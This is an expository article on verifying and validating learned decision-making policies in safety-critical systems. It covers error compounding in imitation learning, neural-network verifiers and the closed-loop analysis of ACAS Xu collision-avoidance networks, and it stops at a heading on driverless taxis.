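# Verifying and Validating Learned Decision-Making in Safety-Critical Systems

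## Learned policies and what it means to verify and validate them

A policy is a rule that a system applies repeatedly to choose an action based on what it observes. Training produces a learned policy, usually as the weights of a neural network, without a programmer writing the rule. Engineers train such policies to drive cars, fly aircraft, move robot arms and recommend drug doses. When a bad action can injure someone, they need to show in advance that the policy is acceptably safe. The engineering discipline for this is verification and validation (V&V).

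Existing verification and validation techniques are poorly suited to learned policies. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out that older techniques for checking decision-making software assume someone coded the logic. Most newer techniques for checking neural networks examine single decisions, such as the labelling of one image, but a policy makes a long sequence of decisions, and each output changes the next input.

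### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a hospital uses a small wheeled robot to carry supplies. Its lidar uses laser pulses to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, and ten times a second the policy picks one of three actions: forward, left or right. The three-action lidar robot comes from *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026); the hospital setting is added here.

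Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), with a set of states $S$ (where the robot is, how fast it is rolling, where the people are) and a set of actions $A$ (the three commands). A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Running the policy produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$. The policy and its environment form a closed loop.

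Two common ways to get the policy are reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation learning. RL trains the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, say +1 for a delivery and −10 for a collision. Imitation learning fits the policy to pairs of state and action recorded while a human expert drives the robot with a joystick, so it needs no reward. Its simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction of the expert's action from the state. According to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, imitation learning is appealing because people often find it easy to demonstrate a task and hard to write a reward that produces the same behaviour.

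### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. Validation means showing that the specification, and the system built to it, are right for the real use. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that the product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that the product achieves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. Either may rely on tests, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Mathematical proof is one strong kind of analysis, but much verification is done without it.

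A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification says that the robot "shall not choose forward when the lidar measures an obstacle less than half a metre ahead." Engineers check every such reading, and the network never chooses forward. Then the robot goes to a ward where nurses leave a low footstool in the corridor. The lidar scans a plane thirty centimetres above the floor, so its beam passes over the stool and the robot drives into it. The robot has still met the requirement, which covers only obstacles the lidar measures, but the hospital needed it to avoid the real obstacles in its path. NASA's *Product Validation* discusses products that fail in this way. Its main remedy is an early and solid account of how people will operate the system, with users involved throughout, and it warns that the alternative can be redesign or even cancellation.

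A similar failure occurred on a public road in March 2018, when a test car under the control of Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Checking the car against that design would not have revealed the omission. There were also other failures. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the inattention of the human operator, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

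Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on evidence, that a system may go into use. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) writes a certification scheme as a triple $\langle p, ToC, \mathcal{E} \rangle$, where $p$ is the property to certify, $ToC$ is the target of certification, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a model for collecting evidence. For the robot these might be "no collision above walking pace", this chassis with this version of the software, and a file of proofs and trial runs. The file usually needs an argument to connect the evidence to the claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard is "acceptably safe" because certification always comes with a tolerated level of risk, as *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (2021) stresses.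 The same paper suggests a process for AI modelled on the driving licence, where an examiner assesses the driver in a car that has already passed its own checks.

How much an authority examines depends on the industry. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), cars have no certification for individual pieces of equipment. A new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms, and manufacturers adopt further standards voluntarily. European rail authorities do certify signalling and speed-control equipment, but it is deterministic and contains no machine learning. Aviation regulators have their own software rules.

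Approvals also tend to come with an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system should work. The first UN regulation for automated lane-keeping, adopted in 2020, limited the ODD to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between directions of traffic, at speeds of up to 60 km/h.

The meaning of "validation" varies between sources. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) uses the word to cover verification as well. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) applies it to methods weaker than proof, such as falsification, which searches for an input that breaks the specification but guarantees nothing if it finds none. *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* (Pullum) keeps the older, separate meanings of "verification"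 and "validation" and holds that they do not change when a system contains AI.

### From one decision to many

A single decision is the easiest part of a policy to check. Step-wise verification specifies a set $X$ of inputs, for example every lidar scan within sensor error of "obstacle dead ahead", and a set $Y$ of unsafe outputs, here those in which forward gets the highest score. If the network computes the function $f$, the property fails exactly when $f(x)$ is in $Y$ for some $x$ in $X$. This check does not require a model of the robot's dynamics or environment.

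Network verifiers, the programs that do this, work in one of two ways. Some search for an offending $x$ and return it as a counterexample. Others pass all of $X$ through the network and compute an over-approximation of the outputs, a set that contains every output the network can produce on $X$ and perhaps some it cannot. If that set does not overlap $Y$, the robot never picks forward anywhere in $X$. If it does, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs the network never produces. The verifier then splits $X$ into smaller pieces and repeats the check on each, in the worst case exponentially many times.

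If the robot carries a heavy load, so that it rolls on for 0.8 metres after the last forward command, the step-wise property is still true. The policy never chooses forward at half a metre, but the robot still hits the obstacle. The hospital wants a property of trajectories: from every starting state in some set $X_0$, at every time $t \geq 0$, the state $s_t$ is not a collision.

One way to prove this is to compute the reachable set (all the states the closed loop can reach from the given starting states), or an over-approximation of it, and show that it contains no collision. Another is to find an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true after every step. For fixed obstacles, "the gap ahead exceeds the stopping distance at the current speed" would work. If this holds at the start and no step can break it, the robot is safe however long it runs. Both methods need a model of how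 the robot and corridor behave, which the step-wise check did not. Marzari and colleagues emphasise that reachability has a further drawback, because the over-approximation becomes looser as the horizon, the number of steps considered, grows.

Testing runs into the length of the sequence as well. Suppose trials show that each decision is safe with probability 0.9999. Ten decisions a second is 36,000 an hour. If errors are independent, the chance of an hour without one is

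$$0.9999^{36000} \approx e^{-3.6} \approx 0.027,$$

or about 2.7%. The average hour contains 3.6 errors. For a 99% chance of a clean hour the error rate per decision would have to fall to roughly 3 in 10 million.

Independence is a poor assumption, however. A lidar scan barely changes in a tenth of a second, so whatever misled the network at one step will probably mislead it at the next. The NTSB found that the system in Tempe detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her correctly. It first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the label several times, as Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* recounts, and it failed to predict that her path would cross the car's lane. At ten decisions a second, that would be 56 consecutive misclassifications with a common cause.

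Clumping of this kind can raise or lower the risk. If the robot's errors come in runs of 36, the average error rate is the same, but there is only one run every ten hours, so the chance of an hour without errors rises to about 90%. However, each run means 3.6 seconds of wrong commands, which would cause a crash, whereas a single wrong command lasting a tenth of a second is probably harmless. The 2.7% figure therefore doesn't predict how any real robot would perform, but it shows that we can conclude little from a per-decision score without knowing how the errors are correlated.

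### Compounding error

Errors are also dependent for a reason peculiar to policies, which is that an error moves the system. Say a cloned policy lets the robot drift ten centimetres towards the wall. The expert never drove that close, the training data contain no such scan, and the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound that later work still starts from. Let the policy disagree with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the task last $T$ steps. Write $J$ for total expected cost and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Then

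$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

Informally, the policy can first go wrong at any of $T$ steps, with probability about $\epsilon$ at each, and a first mistake can at worst spoil every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. The bound is tight, since Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems where the number of extra spoiled steps grows with the square of the horizon. For a one-minute trip of 600 steps and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the bound allows 36 spoiled steps, compared with 0.06 if each mistake spoiled only the step it happened on. Over an hour, $T^2\epsilon$ is 129,600, more than the 36,000 steps in the trip, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

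The extra cost of a learned policy's mistakes depends on whether the robot can recover from them. Ross and colleagues let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy has error $\epsilon$ on the states *it* visits, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which is linear in $T$ as long as $u$ stays small. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for low error on those states. It lets the learned policy control the robot, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The robot would then get the missing examples of being too close to the wall. This does not help where recovery is impossible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, being able to query the expert during training gives no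 improvement over plain cloning.

More recently, Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall then grows linearly with the horizon, provided the class of candidate policies contains the expert's and the policy uses the same rule at every time step. With a separate rule for each step, the growth is quadratic again. They also cloned experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that longer horizons did not worsen performance when total reward was scaled to a fixed range.

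Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can compound much worse when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, and the imitator cannot match the expert exactly. They constructed smooth, stable systems, in which disturbances die away on their own, where any smooth deterministic imitator has an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the horizon. The proof uses two systems that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations, each with an expert whose actions would destabilise the other. In simulation on one such system, sending no commands ended up outperforming every learned policy. Committing to short sequences of actions reduced the error, as did diffusion policies, a more elaborate kind of randomised policy. The theory shows a similar improvement when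 the expert data are spread widely enough. For unstable systems, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid the exponential growth in error.

These results are compatible. The walking task of Foster and colleagues has continuous actions but did not show the exponential blow-up, so the blow-up describes a worst case that many systems will not meet. But a certifier who sees only a low error rate on recorded expert data cannot tell whether a given system will meet it. Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch because it trains on states the policy itself reaches, at least until the real corridor differs from the simulated one.

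### What stands in the way of evidence

Nobody can write a complete specification for how a delivery robot should behave in a hospital corridor. Pullum cites a survey in which engineers said machine learning is hard to engineer partly because it lacks an oracle, a way to determine the right output for each input. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, can express some of the robot's requirements but not others, such as not frightening the patients. For example, the formula $\Box \neg \text{collision} \wedge \Diamond \text{delivered}$ requires that a collision never happens and that a delivery eventually does.

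The reward has the same weakness, and training can exploit it. A reward that counts deliveries and collisions is only a proxy for good service, so a policy can score well by squeezing past people on crutches at full speed. Reward hacking is the term for getting high scores through unwanted behaviour.

A multi-step proof also applies to the real system only as far as its model of the environment is accurate. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume dynamics that engineers know or can approximate accurately, while real systems face disturbances and conditions that change over time. For example, a wet floor increases stopping distance, so a proof that assumes a dry floor no longer applies.

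Rare events are difficult to address with either testing or proof. A harmful situation may occur only once in thousands of hours. The US Department of Defense (2025) tells its test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Worst-case analysis can in principle cover rare events, but over long time horizons it either misses them or produces an over-approximation so loose that it flags everything as potentially unsafe.

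Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy encounters in training or testing and those it encounters in use. If the robot moves to a building with glass doors, which lidar beams pass through, its record in the old building becomes much less useful for predicting how it will perform. More data helps only if it covers the conditions of use, and Pullum observes that there are no strong guarantees about when a data set is large enough.

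The policy described so far acts only on the current scan. But lidar cannot see around corners, so the robot observes only part of the state. Designers often give the policy memory by using a recurrent network, whose hidden state summarises past readings. The same scan can then lead to different actions depending on earlier readings. A verifier has to work out which hidden states a real history could produce, and the standard over-approximations include many that no real history could produce, which leads to false alarms.

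A second robot in the corridor makes verification harder. Each robot may pass its own check, yet the two may still swerve toward the same side when they meet and collide. The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. It is an open question when checking each robot separately is enough to ensure that the team is safe.

Finally, developers retrain learned policies. *Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems* points out that current V&V relies on a system's behaviour staying the same over its lifetime, but learning changes that behaviour. A proof about the old weights does not carry over to the new ones, and earlier test results are also in doubt. Machine-learning engineers call this CACE, for "change anything, change everything".

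### Three axes for sorting the methods

No single technique handles all of this, and "verified" can mean very different things in different papers. Marzari and colleagues classify methods for checking a trained policy along three axes. The first separates formal methods, which cover every case in a mathematically described set, from probabilistic ones, which estimate or bound the chance of a violation. The second is temporal scope, which can be step-wise or multi-step. The third is the strength of the guarantee. A method is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Many fast tools are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes end without a verdict.

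Stronger guarantees take longer to compute. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, one exact method needed 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds to cover 90.5% of that region, with an error of 0.06%. Verifying behavior over multiple steps takes longer still. Only three entries in the survey's table of tools do this, and there are no standard benchmarks for it.

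The axes help classify claims. A proof that a collision-avoidance network never advises the wrong turn over some range of inputs is formal and step-wise, while a proof that two aircraft never collide is formal and multi-step. An estimate based on the mileage of driverless taxis is probabilistic and covers whole journeys, but it comes from road data rather than a verifier, and the survey does not cover such evidence. The survey also leaves out validation, so a sound, complete, multi-step proof of the wrong property would still get the highest rating on all three axes.

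### Neurosymbolic designs

One response to these difficulties is to redesign the system so that its safety depends less on the network. People state requirements and operational design domains in symbols, such as "pedestrian" or "half a metre", while a network works with statistical patterns in numbers. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* treats this semantic gap as the central problem for automated driving.

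Broadly defined, a neurosymbolic design combines a neural network with explicit rules, programs, tables or proofs that people and tools can check. The corridor robot becomes one with a few lines of code that compare the gap ahead with the stopping distance and cut the motor when the margin between them runs out, whatever the network outputs. This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor overrides a learned policy that is about to take the system out of a safe region.

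Definitions of "neuro-symbolic" vary. Marzari and colleagues include any policy paired with a shield, which blocks unsafe actions as they come up, or with a certificate from control theory. The certificate may be a barrier function, which marks out a region the system cannot leave, or a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves stability. Manganaris and colleagues classify the same certificates as formal methods. A narrower definition covers only systems in which a program or logical rules make some of the decisions.

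Marzari and colleagues warn that these designs change what must be verified but do not remove the need for verification. Somebody still has to show that the stopping-distance rule is correct and that the lidar supplying its data can detect a footstool. If the certificate is a neural network, as it often is when nobody can derive one by hand, that network must be verified too.

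## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a network safe and proving the encounter safe

One of the most popular benchmarks for neural-network verifiers is a set of 45 small networks that tell a drone whether to turn, and which way, when another aircraft approaches. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of the individual advisories these networks give in *Reluplex*. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found encounters in which the networks steer the drone into a near collision. The two results are compatible because a proof about one advisory does not establish where the aircraft will be after following a minute of advisories.

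### From a lookup table to 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, and ACAS X is a family of newer systems meant to improve on it. The version for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend and has become an international standard. ACAS Xu is the version for drones, and this section covers the part of it that advises turns.

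Seven quantities describe an encounter between the drone and the other aircraft, the intruder. Five describe horizontal position and motion: the distance $\rho$ between the aircraft, the direction $\theta$ to the intruder measured from the drone's heading, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. The other two are $\tau$, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second, the system picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second).

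Engineers work out the best advisory for each situation in advance. They model the encounter as a Markov decision process whose reward penalises near collisions and needless alerts, and then compute a score $Q(s,a)$ for every advisory $a$ in every state $s$ by repeating the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The score is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected best score afterwards, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes the repeated updates converge. These updates produce a lookup table without trial and error, because the engineers specify the transition probabilities themselves.

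The table of scores is too large for older certified avionics, which need something under about 120 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table takes up hundreds of gigabytes at first, and over 2 GB after engineers reduce it to 120 million states. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and his colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores.

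This is imitation learning with a table as the expert. The cloned robot in the corridor could drift into places its training data left out, but here the data cover the whole grid. The network still disagreed with the table in 2.02% of the grid states. Getting disagreement this low depended on the choice of loss, because in many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network kept the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. A loss that penalised swaps more heavily raised this to 90–94%.

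One large network also ran 50 times slower than the table, so the team trained 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ and five possible previous advisories, which leaves five inputs per network. The networks in the verification benchmark have six hidden layers of 50 units each. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version of the small networks had a near-collision probability of $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$, slightly below the table's $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$.

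These networks were an early research prototype, and findings about them do not show a fault in ACAS Xa or in the ACAS Xu lookup table. Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented and saw formal verification as a possible route to such use.

### Searching for a bad advisory

One safety property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. To make this checkable, Katz and colleagues defined the input set $X$ as a box: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder. These networks output the advisory with the lowest score, so the unsafe output set $Y$ contains every output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

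Reluplex, their verifier, treats the question as a satisfiability problem. It writes the network as a list of linear equations, plus one constraint for each hidden unit. The hidden units are ReLUs, so each constraint sets a unit's output to $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the unit's input. Reluplex adds the conditions that the network's input lies in $X$ and its output in $Y$, then searches for values that satisfy everything at once. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the search shows that none exists, the property holds.

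Verifying the network would be easy without the ReLUs, because the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles linear constraints well. Each ReLU has two linear cases, on and off, so 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to try one by one. Reluplex lets some ReLU constraints be violated temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several repairs have failed to settle it. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest often had only one possible case.

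Reluplex proved the dead-ahead property for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours of computing time. When checking a different property, it found an input where the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the team planned to fix it by retraining. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. This failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the failures acceptable because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory. Whether such a failure is acceptable is a validation question, which the verifier could not have answered.

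Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode 3-SAT, the classic problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. If $q_1, q_2, q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when at least one part of the clause is true and 0 when none is. Add up the $y$ values for all the clauses, and asking whether the sum can equal the number of clauses is the same as solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT too, and nobody knows an algorithm that is.

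### Bounding the outputs

The alternative to searching for a bad input is to bound all the outputs together. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how. Let

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation. Since $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie in $[0,1]$, so the method gives $[0,2]$ for their sum, $f(x)$. But $f(x) = |x|$, so the true range is $[0,1]$. The computed range is too wide because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both be large for the same $x$.

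What the bound proves depends on where the unsafe outputs are:

- If outputs above 3 are unsafe, $[0,2]$ misses them entirely and the network is safe.
- If outputs above −1 are unsafe, $[0,2]$ lies wholly inside the unsafe set, so every input violates the property.
- If outputs above 1.5 are unsafe, the two sets overlap and the bound settles nothing.

Splitting the input at 0 removes the overlap. On $[0,1]$ the second unit is always 0, so the sum lies in $[0,1]$. The same bound holds on the other half, where the first unit is 0. Neither half reaches 1.5, so the network is safe. If the limit were 0.5, the overlap would remain after the split because of real violations, and running the network on $x = 0.8$ would reveal one.

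Branch and bound automates this splitting. It can divide the input set or fix one ReLU as on or off. Modern tools also use tighter bounds than intervals, bounding each unit above and below by linear functions of the input. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies below the line $(1+x)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ below $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels the $x$ terms and gives an upper bound of exactly 1 without splitting. These bounds suit graphics processors, which can work on many parts of the problem at once.

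Researchers compare such tools at a yearly competition. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight teams entered, with 20 benchmarks in two tracks, still including the ACAS Xu networks. First place went to α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and third to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, because a verifier that wrongly reports "safe" is worse than none. For example, a rival team found that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on one image-recognition benchmark, where the outside optimiser it relied on could report that no counterexample existed when one did. Reluplex had a similar weakness, since it used rounded arithmetic for speed and Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that rounding never changed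 a verdict. A certifier would therefore need evidence about the verifier as well as the network.

### Adding the aircraft

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe properties of single advisories as only "sanity checks that ought to hold". To prove that the aircraft stay apart, they had to model how the aircraft move. Parts of ACAS X were not public, so they built two open systems inspired by early versions of it: HorizontalCAS (HCAS), which advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS), which advises climbs and descents.

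The method divides the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a network verifier finds every advisory the network could issue there. The method then works out which cells the encounter could move to one second later, given limits on how sharply each aircraft can turn or accelerate. Following these links gives an over-approximation of the ways an encounter can unfold. If no chain of cells leads to a near mid-air collision, defined for VCAS as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, then no real encounter within those limits can lead to one.

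Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe in this way, and showed how to allow for pilot delay and sensor error. The guarantee failed when they loosened the limits on the aircraft's movements far enough. The proofs also covered only a narrow set of encounters. In HCAS the drone always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and in the VCAS analysis the intruder flew level. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) later used a model of VCAS in which the aircraft's movements are random, so its guarantees are probabilities that are only as accurate as that model.

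### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove the original 45 networks safe at every speed in their operating range: 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They assumed the easiest conditions they could for the networks: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone's speed is also constant, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

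They made two changes to the usual approach. One was to round the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to the network. This in effect turns the network back into a lookup table with a finite number of possible inputs, so one can check it just by running it on each of them, whatever its size or design.

The other change was to work backward from the collision. Bak and Tran divided all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, with no vertical separation left, into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, their algorithm computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, keeps only those in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, and repeats the process from there. If no earlier states remain, that collision cannot happen in the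 rounded system. If it reaches states in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin, it has found a complete path to a near collision.

Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed it from the start with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this process must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real failure of the original one.

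It ended with real failures, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. They give four encounters in detail:

| Encounter | One-second steps | Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 59 | 140 | 1,113 | The turn starts as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still nearly collide |
| Tail chase | 62 | 114 | 1,100 | The drone is already clear of the intruder's path and turns back into it |
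| Fast drone | 76 | 964 | 1,198 | The drone keeps turning right in the last few seconds, when stopping would probably have avoided the near collision |
| Slower intruder | 159 | 111 | 390 | At step 142 the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right |

The jump in the last encounter happens just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of the scale. Bak and Tran think this likely caused the near collision.

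The tail chase worried the researchers most because the system caused a near collision that would not have happened without it. Collision-avoidance systems are usually evaluated by comparing the number of near collisions in simulation with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some near collisions.

More simulation would not reliably have found all of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and repeated this a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were losing their separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. The simulations also missed near collisions at more extreme speeds. The fastest drone in any simulated near collision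 flew at 452 feet per second, less than half the speed of the drone in the table.

The earlier HCAS proof could succeed because of the speeds it assumed. Most of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, while the HCAS drone was slightly faster than its intruder. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the HCAS values, they too proved the (rounded) system safe. Their proof took 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is at most about two processor-hours, compared with 227 for the HCAS analysis. The gain is large, though only the HCAS proof allowed the intruder to turn.

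They also proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers only the system with rounding, so an aircraft would need the rounding built in for the proof to apply. It also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft each fly head-on at 1,000 feet per second, they get 2,000 feet closer between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. Checking once a second does not affect their counterexamples, because in those the aircraft are too close at the moment of the check.

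### Why the single-advisory proofs missed this

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested cover little of the space of possible encounters. None of the 62 states in the tail chase falls inside the input set of any of the ten properties. The dead-ahead property, for instance, assumes that the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, but the drone in the tail chase flies at 114.

Even within its input set, satisfying the dead-ahead property does little to prevent a collision. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. In that time a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways, so the advisory comes far too late to matter. The property would hold even if the network turned the drone the wrong way.

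Adding more properties of this type would help only up to a point. In the tail chase, the first turn comes when the intruder is more than 54,000 feet away. A single weak right turn at that distance is not dangerous in itself, but the network repeats it 47 times in a row, which turns the drone about 70 degrees and back into the intruder's path. Writing a property that forbids the first turn would require knowing what the network will do for the next minute, which is what the closed-loop analysis computes.

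Bak and Tran tested only the networks, not the lookup table, so it is unclear whether the compression introduced these failures or the table already had them. Designers who want to keep the networks can also protect them with a lookup-table safety net or a proven control envelope.

### Where the tools stand in 2026

Step-wise tools have become fast, and some, called enumeration tools, now map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output rather than only answering yes or no. Engineers can use the map to decide where to retrain the network or add a safeguard. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues on the VCAS benchmark, exact mapping took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic tool covered about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. A second probabilistic tool took 0.65 seconds and made fewer errors, and PREMAP mapped 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without including any safe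 inputs. The faster tools are useful for debugging, but they miss almost a tenth of the unsafe region, which a certifier would also want to know about.

Other tools estimate how likely a bad advisory is when the sensors are noisy. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the possible inputs into boxes that are proved safe, proved unsafe or undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. Their algorithm keeps dividing the undecided boxes until the two limits are close. They tested it on ACAS Xu and other networks, but each result still covers only a single decision.

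*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, the most recent advance in verifying closed loops. Most older tools either computed the reachable set one step at a time, so the over-approximation grew until it was useless, or turned the whole loop into one large optimisation problem, which was precise but too slow for big networks. CLIPPER joins the network and the equations of motion for all the time steps into a single graph, then applies the same linear bounds and branch and bound that work for single decisions. It can split a ReLU, as before, or split the set of possible states at any time step.

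CLIPPER solved ten of 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify control systems. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight. The specification holds in eight of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER proved six of those. The specification does not hold in the other four, where solving the problem meant computing the reachable sets. On a steering problem called Unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, CORA took 13, and two older optimisation-based tools took 3,941 and 16,348. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problems. Those results are inconclusive and do not mean that the two systems are unsafe.

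Longer sequences remain hard to verify. A controller that updates more often usually performs better because it reacts to newer data. But ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that more updates mean more steps to analyse, and each step adds some error to the over-approximation. Earlier work on a taxiing aircraft had found that raising the update rate shrank the region that could be proved safe. ACAS Xu updates once a second, while the corridor robot updates ten times a second.

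The ARCH-COMP problems run for 10 to 50 steps with a single network in control. All four of Bak and Tran's encounters are longer, and the system switches between networks during each one. There are no standard multi-step benchmarks for learned policies, so each team chooses its own aircraft speeds, starting states and time limit, and a faster run time may just mean that the problem was easier.

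## Driverless taxis: how many miles show that a policy is safe

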